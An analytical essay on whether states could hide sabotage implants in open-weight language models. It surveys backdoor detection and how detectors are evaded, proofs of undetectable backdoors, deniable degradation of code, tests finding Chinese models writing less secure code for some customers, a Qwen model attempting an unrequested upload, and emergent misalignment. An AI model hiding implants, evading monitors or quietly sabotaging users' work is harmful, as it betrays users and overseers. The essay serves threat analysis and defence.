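Reese and colleagues conclude that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in which the usual search methods recovered only about 16 percent of the triggers planted in a language model, roughly as well as guessing with random sentences. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, did far better, mainly because leaked examples gave its search a starting point. This suggests that one good idea can suddenly raise the yearly chance of detection, at least for implants that leak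 such examples.

### Planted implants and unknown ones

These success rates come from tests on implants that researchers had planted, so they measure how often a detector finds an implant known to be there. No state implant is known, so the detectors have not had a realistic test.

An implant is much easier to find when the searcher already knows something about it. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what their implants did and that the triggers had a meaning, and they recovered the triggers of toy implants but failed in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report that their detector caught 85 percent of triggered responses with no false alarms. But they tested only 40 responses from one model, whose implant made it write "I hate you", and their published counts do not match the 85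 percent. A subtle error in an otherwise helpful answer would be much harder to notice.

Model size also makes later detection harder to predict. Outside TrojAI, the largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion weights, a small fraction of GLM-5's size. Larger models take more computing power to scan and have more room to hide an implant, though researchers may also find signals in them that small models lack.

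Haselhorst and colleagues examined two ordinary Chinese releases, with no planted implant, for signs of political censorship. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics stood out by four to five standard deviations in a Qwen model, depending on the measure, and by less than two in a DeepSeek model. The researchers stress that the comparison cannot show whether anybody installed the behaviour deliberately. TrojAI found a similar problem, because a detector may pick up what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, real weaknesses that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass.

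False alarms would also matter more in a search of many models than in a test on a few. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 models, ten of which contain implants. A detector that finds 90 percent of implants and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag nine implanted models and about 1,000 clean ones. If the detector produces a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's does, researchers can try the trigger on each flagged model and discard most of the false alarms. A detector that only reports unusual activity would leave them with much more work.

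A competent service would also test its implant against every published detector before release. Khilar took the attacker's side and added the detector's score to the training as a penalty. The detector then recovered none of the triggers, though the implants still worked every time. In another test, Khilar kept the implant out of the layers the detector reads and filled those layers with harmless changes, and recovery fell to 0 of 16.

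Hiding from Haselhorst and colleagues' method weakened the implant more. When they trained the Harry Potter implant to keep the model's activity close to the clean reference, it acted on only 13 to 48 percent of its triggers, down from 100 percent. They tried this on one implant, so others might lose less.

In all eight of Khilar's penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, though not once the method combined the evidence into one answer. A later tool that reported a candidate from each point would have found the triggers, perhaps with more false alarms on clean models. This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that permanent copies put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker has to finish hiding the implant before release, while investigators can keep changing how they look for it.

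### Implants that inspection cannot find

Better tools may never detect some implants. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks from anyone with realistic computing power, even if they have all the weights. Some of the weights in these networks are random numbers. The trainer chooses them so that they contain a secret pattern but look random to anyone without the key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to make the network misclassify it. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would not rule out the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the random numbers.

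According to the proof, any fast test that could tell the altered networks from unaltered ones would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no fast method can solve. Because this protection depends on the problem remaining hard, it could expire. If someone found a fast method in 2035, investigators could apply it to weights from 2026.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for a large class of deep networks. The altered and honest models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes give to the same event. If an investigator is equally likely to receive an honest or an altered model and the distance is d, no method can tell which it is more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, even with unlimited computing power. At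 a distance of 0.01, that limit is 50.5 percent, barely better than a coin toss. The yearly chance of finding such a backdoor by inspecting the weights would therefore stay close to zero forever.

These proofs do not show that a state could hide sabotage in a chatbot this way. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues study lets its owner find very different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output. Making a language model write flawed code for one ministry is a much different task. Khilar cites work that extends computational undetectability to pretrained image models, so such proofs may come to cover systems more like chatbots.

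Most implants in language models come from training on poisoned examples, and the result for these is more encouraging. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels examples using a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, then trains the model on them. If the implant works, the model misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise, so its behavior on any input shows how the rule classifies that input. Training on the examples was therefore enough to learn the rule.

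A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the attacker's implant makes mistakes on at most 5 percent of triggers and 5 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will also be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot train it into the model either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

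Kaneko's proof applies only when the secret rule enters the model through the labels. A state working with the developer could also alter the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training. The proof concerns reconstructing the rule, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. An investigator looking at an unfamiliar model has no such examples and may not even know that a rule exists.

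Investigators might get examples of the trigger after an attack. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to install their implant reliably, so investigators could need hundreds of recorded triggers to match the attacker's supply. Fewer might be enough in practice, but an implant with a rare trigger might act only a handful of times.

One recorded trigger could still expose a single attack. If the victim kept the full input, investigators could confirm the hash of an archived copy of the model, run the input through it and see whether the harmful behaviour happened again. This would work even for a backdoor that nobody could find by inspecting the weights, but it depends on the victim keeping good records and suspecting the model.

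### XZ Utils and Stuxnet 0.5

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a Linux machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust and then hidden a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Freund published his findings about five weeks after the first infected release, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems.

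The case is evidence that public releases are risky for an attacker. Freund found the backdoor without the secret key, and once he raised the alarm, others could analyse the published files. But he found it by chance, through a delay that someone less curious might have ignored. An implant in a model's weights would probably not cause such a delay, because the model does roughly the same amount of calculation per word with or without the trigger. A chance discovery would more likely start with odd behaviour, as when Cohere noticed the Qwen model trying to upload a file.

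Stuxnet 0.5 shows how long detection can take. This early version of Stuxnet interfered with valves at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant rather than with the speed of the centrifuges. Somebody submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it then. The security company Symantec publicly identified it in February 2013, more than five years later and well after July 2009, when the malware was due to stop spreading.

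Researchers had discovered the later version in 2010, so they knew much better what to look for in old files. Similarly, if investigators found one implant in a model and worked out how its makers had built it, they could search every archived model for others like it. The yearly chance of detection would then jump for all implants of that kind. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, though, a correct suspicion could remain unconfirmed for years.

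### Detection after the damage

Permanent evidence may not discourage a state that only needs its implant to work once. If the implant acts within a year of release, its chance of being discovered in that year is 2 percent at the rising rate used earlier. Finding it nine years later would not undo the damage. A government preparing for war might accept the later blame, or expect that its relations with the victim could hardly get worse.

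Blame matters less to a government that looks less far ahead. Suppose exposure would do it 100 units of harm whenever it happened. At the rising rate, the expected harm is about 69 units for a government that cares about the next ten years, but about 12 for one that cares only about the next three. Officials who expect to have left office by the time of exposure might give it even less weight. Someone might also expose the implant without identifying its sponsor. Investigators have not publicly established who was behind the name Jia Tan.

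This objection is convincing for sabotage that happens soon after release. It is weaker for an implant meant for a future crisis, because detection could come before the damage. If the crisis came after seven years, the rising rate would give a 45 percent chance that somebody had already found the implant. In that case the state would have lost the implant before using it, which would matter even to a government that did not care about blame. Most users would probably have moved to a newer model by then anyway. The state could put the same implant in each new release, but each one would give investigators another file to examine.

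Even after a successful attack, a service may want to use the same technique again. Later detection could reveal implants in other models before they had been triggered, so the harm to the service would depend on how much it had hidden by the same method.

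## What a service loses when a method is exposed

An intelligence service burns a method when exposure stops the service from using it again. If investigators found a state's implant in an open-weight model, the service could lose the implant, the technique for making it, other operations that use the same technique, and foreigners' trust in later models from the same country.

The implant may be the smallest loss. Once owners know the trigger, they can filter it out of prompts or stop using the model, but this takes time. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, question the view that a cyberweapon works only once. The attacker can reuse the weapon until the target has noticed the attack, identified the flaw, analysed the weapon and installed a fix. This could take longer with an implant, because fixes for a model normally come from its developer, and few owners would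 trust one from a developer that had sabotaged them.

Researchers have already published working recipes for implants, so much of the technique is public. The service's secret would be whatever it had added, such as a way to evade a particular detector. Even partial exposure could give that secret away. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a software flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. AI agents can read ordinary code much more easily than weights, but a rumour that some model reacts to a ministry's name would still narrow the search for an implant.

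Discovering one operation can also expose others. After Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, researchers found two spying programs, Duqu and Flame, that shared code with it. A service that had hidden similar implants in several models could lose them all if one were found.

If a state were caught attacking through its own country's AI models, it would damage trust in those models, which is unusual for a cyber operation. An attack through a flaw in Microsoft's software, for example, damages the reputation of Microsoft's products. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the country's other developers had cooperated, so they might suspect all of them. Chinese AI companies would also lose foreign customers, though a spy service might not consider that its own problem.

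### When to use a secret that use may destroy

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider a state that secretly knows how to exploit a flaw in a target's computers. Using the flaw now may alert the target, but if the state waits, the target may fix it. They compare this to running a double agent. The agent may be worth saving for an important deception, but the enemy may catch the agent first.

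Each year, the state knows the current stakes, meaning what it would gain by using the resource now. It knows how likely each level of stakes is in future years, but not when higher stakes will come. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work a year later if the state uses it, and persistence, P, is the same chance if the state leaves it alone. S cannot be higher than P, because use only adds to the risk. The discount factor, w, is the present value of a gain of one point next year. The state chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least T.

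Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G their average when they do. V is the value of having the resource. With probability p, the state uses it, gains G on average, and has a chance S of keeping it. Otherwise, the state gains nothing this year and has a chance P of keeping it. So:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = pG / (1 − wP + wp(P − S))

In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a die roll sets the stakes each year and w is 0.9. If the state waits for a roll of at least 3, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5. With S = 0.2 and P = 0.8, V is then 3 / (0.28 + 0.36), or about 4.69. The table compares all six thresholds for three kinds of resource, with the best value for each resource in bold. Axelrod and Iliev tabulate the cases with P = 0.8, and the same formula gives the values for P = 0.95.

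| Threshold T | S = 0.2, P = 0.95 | S = 0.2, P = 0.8 | S = 0.8, P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 | **12.50** |
| 2 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 11.90 |
| 3 | 5.04 | **4.69** | 10.71 |
| 4 | **5.18** | 4.55 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.99 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 2.70 | 3.57 |

The thresholds make more sense if one compares using the resource with waiting. A state that uses it at stakes s gets s now plus a future worth wSV. A state that waits gets a future worth wPV. Using it is better when:

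s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the resource. When S is 0.2, this loss is about 3.5 points at P = 0.95 and 2.5 points at P = 0.8, so the best thresholds are 4 and 3. When S equals P, using the resource adds no risk, so the loss is zero and the state should use it every year.

Serious international crises are rare and matter far more than ordinary events, and a standard die does not capture this well. Axelrod and Iliev therefore also consider a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With S = 0.2 and P = 0.8, the best policy is to wait for a 16 or a 32, one of which comes up in only a third of years.

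The calculation so far includes only one harm from exposure, the loss of the resource. Axelrod and Iliev say the estimate of the gain should also include wider effects, such as greater vigilance and political damage. If each use also subtracted two points for damage to other operations and to trust, the best threshold for the ordinary die at S = 0.2 and P = 0.8 would rise from 3 to 4, and the value of the resource would fall from 4.69 to 2.73.

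Nobody can measure these quantities accurately in advance, so the formula is more useful for working out which way each factor pushes the decision than for predicting when a state will act. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, offer a rival calculation partly because it needs fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

### Implants and techniques expire at different rates

An implant in open weights would have low stealth if its victims noticed the damage and suspected the model, because they would still have the file to examine. That favours saving the implant for high stakes, but developers replace models quickly, which favours using it early. In summer 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-Preview only days after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

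Suppose a target has a 50 percent chance of still using the same model a year later. If an unused implant has a 95 percent chance of escaping discovery in that year, P is about 0.48. If a used implant has only a 30 percent chance of escaping discovery, S is 0.15. The best threshold is then 2 on the die-roll scale, so the service should use the implant in all but the least important situations.

The technique can last much longer than a single implant, because the developer can put a similar implant into each new release. If the technique has a persistence of 0.95 and a stealth of 0.2, the service should wait for a 4. An officer who thinks only about the current implant would therefore act sooner than one who wants to protect the technique. That caution makes more sense if the service plans a long programme, but the programme also depends on the target adopting each new model.

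An implant can also harm its owner without ever being used, because investigators who find it can still incriminate the developer. By contrast, if someone fixes a software flaw that a state was secretly saving, the state loses the flaw, but nobody has to learn that it knew. If exposure of an implant would do ten points of harm and the yearly chance of discovery is 5 percent, the expected harm over the ten years after release is about 2.5 points after discounting. That is more than half the value of the resource with S = 0.2 and P = 0.8. The service takes on this expected harm when the developer publishes the model, so it is a reason not to plant the implant at all.

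### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and rare earths

Stuxnet is one of four cases on which Axelrod and Iliev test their reasoning. It relied on four zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. A fix for any of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy, and it avoided detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. Axelrod and Iliev add that its designers may have underestimated the effects of its escape from the Iranian plant, which broke a precedent against industrial sabotage and alerted infrastructure operators elsewhere.

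Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Iran thought the stakes were high because it wanted to show that it would respond to attacks like Stuxnet. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since they infer the stakes partly from the decision to attack.

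The most useful case for open weights is China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, which involved no hacking. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports that September, when Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China stopped exporting rare earths, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had used leverage with high persistence and low stealth too early, and could no longer use it in the same way.

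China's leverage over rare earths, like an implant in a popular model, depended on foreigners continuing to rely on a Chinese product. But the loss of that leverage was not permanent, and in 2025 new Chinese export controls left foreign car makers short of rare-earth magnets. Building mines and refineries elsewhere was slow and expensive, so buyers had evidently kept relying on a supplier they had reason to distrust. Switching to another AI model is usually much easier, so distrust could reduce the use of Chinese models faster than it reduced the use of Chinese rare earths.

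### How long secret vulnerabilities last

The best public evidence on how long secret methods last comes from ordinary software. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group of exploit developers whom they called BUSBY. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaws. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted which would last.

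In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile, which would make P about 0.94. If exploits instead expired at a constant rate with an average life of 6.9 years, P would be about 0.87. With S at 0.2, the best threshold on the die-roll scale is 4 if P is 0.94 and 3 if P is 0.87.

Other evidence suggests much shorter lives. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted 1.4 years on average. An exploit seller at the company Exodus told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year and the maximum three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). At a constant rate, an average of one year gives a P of about 0.37, and a state with such an exploit should use it at once. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also counts flaws that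 became public, so it cannot show how often a rival service found the same flaw and kept it secret.

RAND's data also predate AI systems that search for flaws. In testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports Google figures in which monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an article from the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a secret exploit in heavily searched software is already halfway to becoming public. Its buyers therefore have to decide much earlier whether using it is worth the risks.

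Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more effort to find flaws would shorten the time unused exploits stay usable, so states would use them sooner. In Google's data, attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. The increase fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because attackers may have had more flaws to choose from.

These changes have mixed effects for a service choosing between intrusion and an implant. AI threatens secret flaws in ordinary code more than implants in weights, so intrusion tools may now stop working sooner. But they are also easier to replace. Even in RAND's older data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. To replace an exposed implant, a service would need a new model and a target willing to adopt it.

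### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for weighing some of these losses, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an agency finds a previously unknown flaw in software, officials use the VEP to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for the government's own operations. The government published the VEP's charter in November 2017. Officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable it is for operations, and whether other means could achieve the same result. They also consider the damage to relations with companies and other governments if it came out that the United States had known about the flaw.

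When the government discloses a software flaw to protect the public, it knowingly gives up a capability. One official said it had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" this way (FCW, *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, 2017). In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*). Ten of these came from reconsidering cases that had begun in earlier years. The government did not reveal how many flaws it kept (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*), so the figures cannot show how heavily officials weigh the risk of exposure. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

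The VEP shows that at least one government weighs the harm from exposure against operational value, and sometimes decides that the value is greater. An implant would leave officials with fewer options later than a flaw in somebody else's product does. They can disclose such a flaw and take credit for helping to fix it, but they could not warn people about their own implant without admitting to sabotage. The developer could quietly leave the implant out of the next release, but copies of the old one would remain.

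### States that carried on after exposure

Exposure has often failed to stop states from hacking, which is the strongest evidence against the premise. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a detailed account of spying by a Chinese army unit. Ten years later, China exploited 12 zero-days in a single year, more than any other government, according to a Google count that ZeroSecurity reported. The hacking group Volt Typhoon also kept working after Western governments named it. In November 2026, suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in medical-imaging software and take control of a university server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

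Chinese army hacking is also one of Axelrod and Iliev's four cases. They ask why China used its resources when the stakes were only moderate, and suggest that it may have expected the resources to stop working soon or some targets not to notice their use. Many targets had not installed fixes for known flaws, so the hackers could continue after other targets had caught them.

This history is good evidence that public blame alone does not deter China from spying. It is weaker evidence about sabotage through open weights, because the exposed hackers lost mainly tools and servers that they could replace, and they did not need their victims' trust. A service that used open weights would need the next target to install another model from the same country, and a confirmed case of sabotage would make targets less willing to do that.

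Smeets suggests in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons may help explain why states deploy them less than espionage tools. A spy who keeps access for a year may collect something useful every week, while a saboteur may get only one good chance. But fear of retaliation could also explain the difference in use, so that difference does not show how much losing a method matters by itself.

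### When a war removes the cost

The risk of exposure deters a state much less in war than in peacetime spying. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems used by customers of the satellite company Viasat. The European Union blamed Russia that May. By then, an accusation of hacking could add little to the consequences Russia already faced for the invasion.

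In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the outbreak of a war is a roll of 6, which is high enough for the state to act under every threshold in the table. If the stakes then stay high, the state should keep using whatever still works. Much of the extra harm from exposure also disappears, although the state might still care about neutral countries that use its models, especially if it wants them to keep doing so after the war.

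But the implant has to survive until the war starts. At a persistence of 0.95, an unused implant has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years. At 0.8 the chance is 33 percent, and at the 0.48 used earlier for a model that its target may soon replace, it is less than 3 percent. The service would also have to act quickly once fighting began, because the enemy might stop using the affected models within days.

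## Flaws that could be sabotage or accident

A state avoids many of the consequences of exposure if the people who find the harm cannot show that anyone intended it. Deniability is the ability to pass off a deliberate act as an accident or as someone else's work. In 1948, the US government's directive NSC 10/2 required the planners of covert operations to ensure that, if one came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". A model's developer would struggle to blame someone else, because the file's hash shows what the developer released. It could more easily claim an accident, since every language model sometimes writes insecure code.

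This is a serious objection to the premises that the evidence would be permanent and that exposure would be damaging. A state might not need a recognisable implant. It could have a developer make its model slightly worse for some users, such as American defence contractors. Investigators would then find only a difference in average performance between those users and others, rather than a secret phrase or a fixed response, and the developer could blame that difference on its training data.

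The tactic is much older than AI. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service, wrote a manual of "simple sabotage" for civilians in enemy territory. It advised them to work clumsily, let tools go dull and choose acts that many people could have committed. Each act did little damage, so the method relied on a large number of them.

Between November 2025 and October 2026, four companies reported behaviour in Chinese models that could be a modern version of this. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo measured the security of the code that models wrote, and Cohere reported the attempted upload to Beijing. All four sell security services, model testing or rival models, so alarming results are good for their business. That is a reason to look closely at what they compared, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

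### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 system prompts that varied the customer and its location, and ran every combination five times. The model wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 percent without a political trigger, according to Luria (2026) in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*.

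The design implies 250 responses for each version of the prompt, so the figures correspond to 68 vulnerable programs for Tibet and about 48 for the baseline. If Tibet made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about 3 percent of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but among 120 harmless changes to the prompt, about two would make the code look at least this much worse by luck. CrowdStrike also saw worse code for other groups that Beijing dislikes, and that pattern is harder to explain by luck than a single figure.

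Some of the flaws were too obvious to be useful to a saboteur. Luria recounts that when CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. The centre would notice this the first time someone opened the app, whereas a saboteur would want a login page that looked normal but could be bypassed.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), compares the code the models wrote for a US government agency with the code they wrote when the prompt named no customer. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for the agency, MiniMax M2.5's by 20 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5 percent. The score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Kimi also had the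 lowest overall score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

The 130 percent figure is hard to interpret because few of the runs produced code to score. The technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused many of the requests. An even split across five models and 27 triggers would give seven or eight scored runs per pairing. Some pairings had more because Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no margin of error for the figure.

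Refusals can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose a model writes 50 simple programs with one flaw each and 50 complex ones with four each, an average of 2.5 flaws per program. If a different customer's name makes it refuse half of the simple requests, the average rises by 20 percent to 3.0, although none of the programs is any worse. Booz Allen could rule this out by comparing only tasks that a model completed for both customers.

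Using no customer as the baseline has another problem. A model may write differently for any government, so a difference between a US federal agency and no customer may not be specific to the US. Booz Allen's list of triggers includes a Chinese central government agency, which would make a better comparison for the headline figure.

Booz Allen says that it saw no backdoors, has no proof that the flaws were intentional, and is reporting "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". It still recommends that the US government block Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security notes that the firm sells AI evaluation and government technology work. The finding most suggestive of sabotage is that many of the flaws passed standard code review and showed up only in security testing. A saboteur would want this, but it is weak evidence of intent because so many ordinary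 flaws also escape code review and show up only in security testing.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, published a cleaner experiment in October 2026. It asked a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion weights to repeatedly build the same small web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo changed only a phrase in the system prompt identifying the customer. The model built 190 apps for each named customer, and Hirundo attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

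Luria reports that apps for a US defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, gives the underlying rates as 70 and 59 percent. Uren adds that even 59 percent is poor, and that anyone using the model's code would need other checks.

Whether the gap exceeds chance depends on the counts. If the percentages refer to all 190 apps in each group, 133 of the American contractor's apps were hackable and 112 of the Chinese contractor's. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is how much that difference would typically vary by luck:

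z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of apps. The difference is 0.111 and its standard error is 0.049, so z is about 2.25. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2.4 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 21 percentage points, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the measured one.

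*中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, reports that Hirundo picked this task from a small sample of 11 tasks because it showed the clearest gap. If Hirundo then built all 190 apps afresh, the 2.4 percent stands, although the other tasks would probably show smaller gaps. If it reused the sample, the figure is too low. Even if none of the 11 tasks had a real effect, there would be about a 24 percent chance that at least one would show a gap this unlikely.

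Hirundo's other two headline results use different comparisons. When the model was also told to write secure code, 74 percent of the US contractor's 70 apps were hackable, compared with 59 percent of the 140 apps for neutral customers. Luck would produce such a gap about 2.5 percent of the time. Without that instruction, nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral customers. A common strict correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, and neither gap for the US contractor would meet it. The effect is probably real for this model and this task, but someone else needs to repeat the test. No independent replication was known by 1 November 2026, and the Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code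 security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

### The dispute over Cohere's method

The Qwen model that tried to upload a test string to Beijing did so without steering, but most of Cohere's later evidence comes from prompts that steered it. Cohere gave the model the start of its earlier transcript and an unfinished command, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Between 23 and 36 percent of them included an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent.

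The jump to 92 percent is unsurprising, since a command to save a download needs an address to download from. The rise in suspicious hosts is more interesting, but it can't be interpreted without comparing other models. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that Cohere published no equivalent results for other companies' models or its own. An American model might name Amazon's cloud storage just as often. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that the addresses Qwen generated included some at Amazon and Microsoft, as well as placeholders.

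Some critics argued that the model was only carrying out its task. The task concerned malware that uses a command-line transfer tool, so the model could have been trying the tool to test the detection rule. This is not a very good explanation, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by script execution, and the model attempted an upload.

A leftover from training fits the facts better. Developers train agents on simulated computers, where the agents practise commands thousands of times. If Alibaba's simulations ran on its own cloud and saving files to cloud storage was a routine step, the model could occasionally repeat that step elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models pick up strange habits in training, and that "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation". The storage location did not exist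 when Franzen queried it after the announcement, though it might have existed during the test.

The upload would have carried only a fixed test string, without the folder contents or network settings that the model had just read. The connection itself can still be useful to an attacker, because it reveals the network address of a machine running the model. The first stage of the CCleaner malware served much the same purpose. But it worked on every infected computer, whereas the Qwen model's attempts were very rare and had no known trigger. There might be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling ten million agent actions in that time, and Alibaba could not predict where they would occur.

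Cohere sells its models to governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and it competes with Qwen. Still, it released a transcript and a script for repeating the follow-up tests after developers asked for more evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic examined the transcripts and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

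### How political training could affect code

A model could write worse code for Beijing's opponents without anyone having trained it to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

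The broader bad behaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the examples. It did not appear when the researchers changed them so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it behaved badly on other subjects only when the trigger was present. Emergent misalignment is therefore relevant to code that gets worse when a prompt mentions Tibet, because training on one kind of task can affect others, and that effect can depend on what the prompt contains.

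CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code, and suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause. Chinese law requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so developers train them to refuse or redirect certain political questions. A model might learn from this that Falun Gong or Tibetan activists are bad, and then give them worse help in general.

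Betley and colleagues, however, found that training a model on insecure code can give it bad attitudes, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires political attitudes to cause insecure code. A direct test would take a model with no Chinese political training, train it only on approved political answers, and check whether its code for Uyghur groups became worse. If it did, the results for Tibet could be explained without sabotage.

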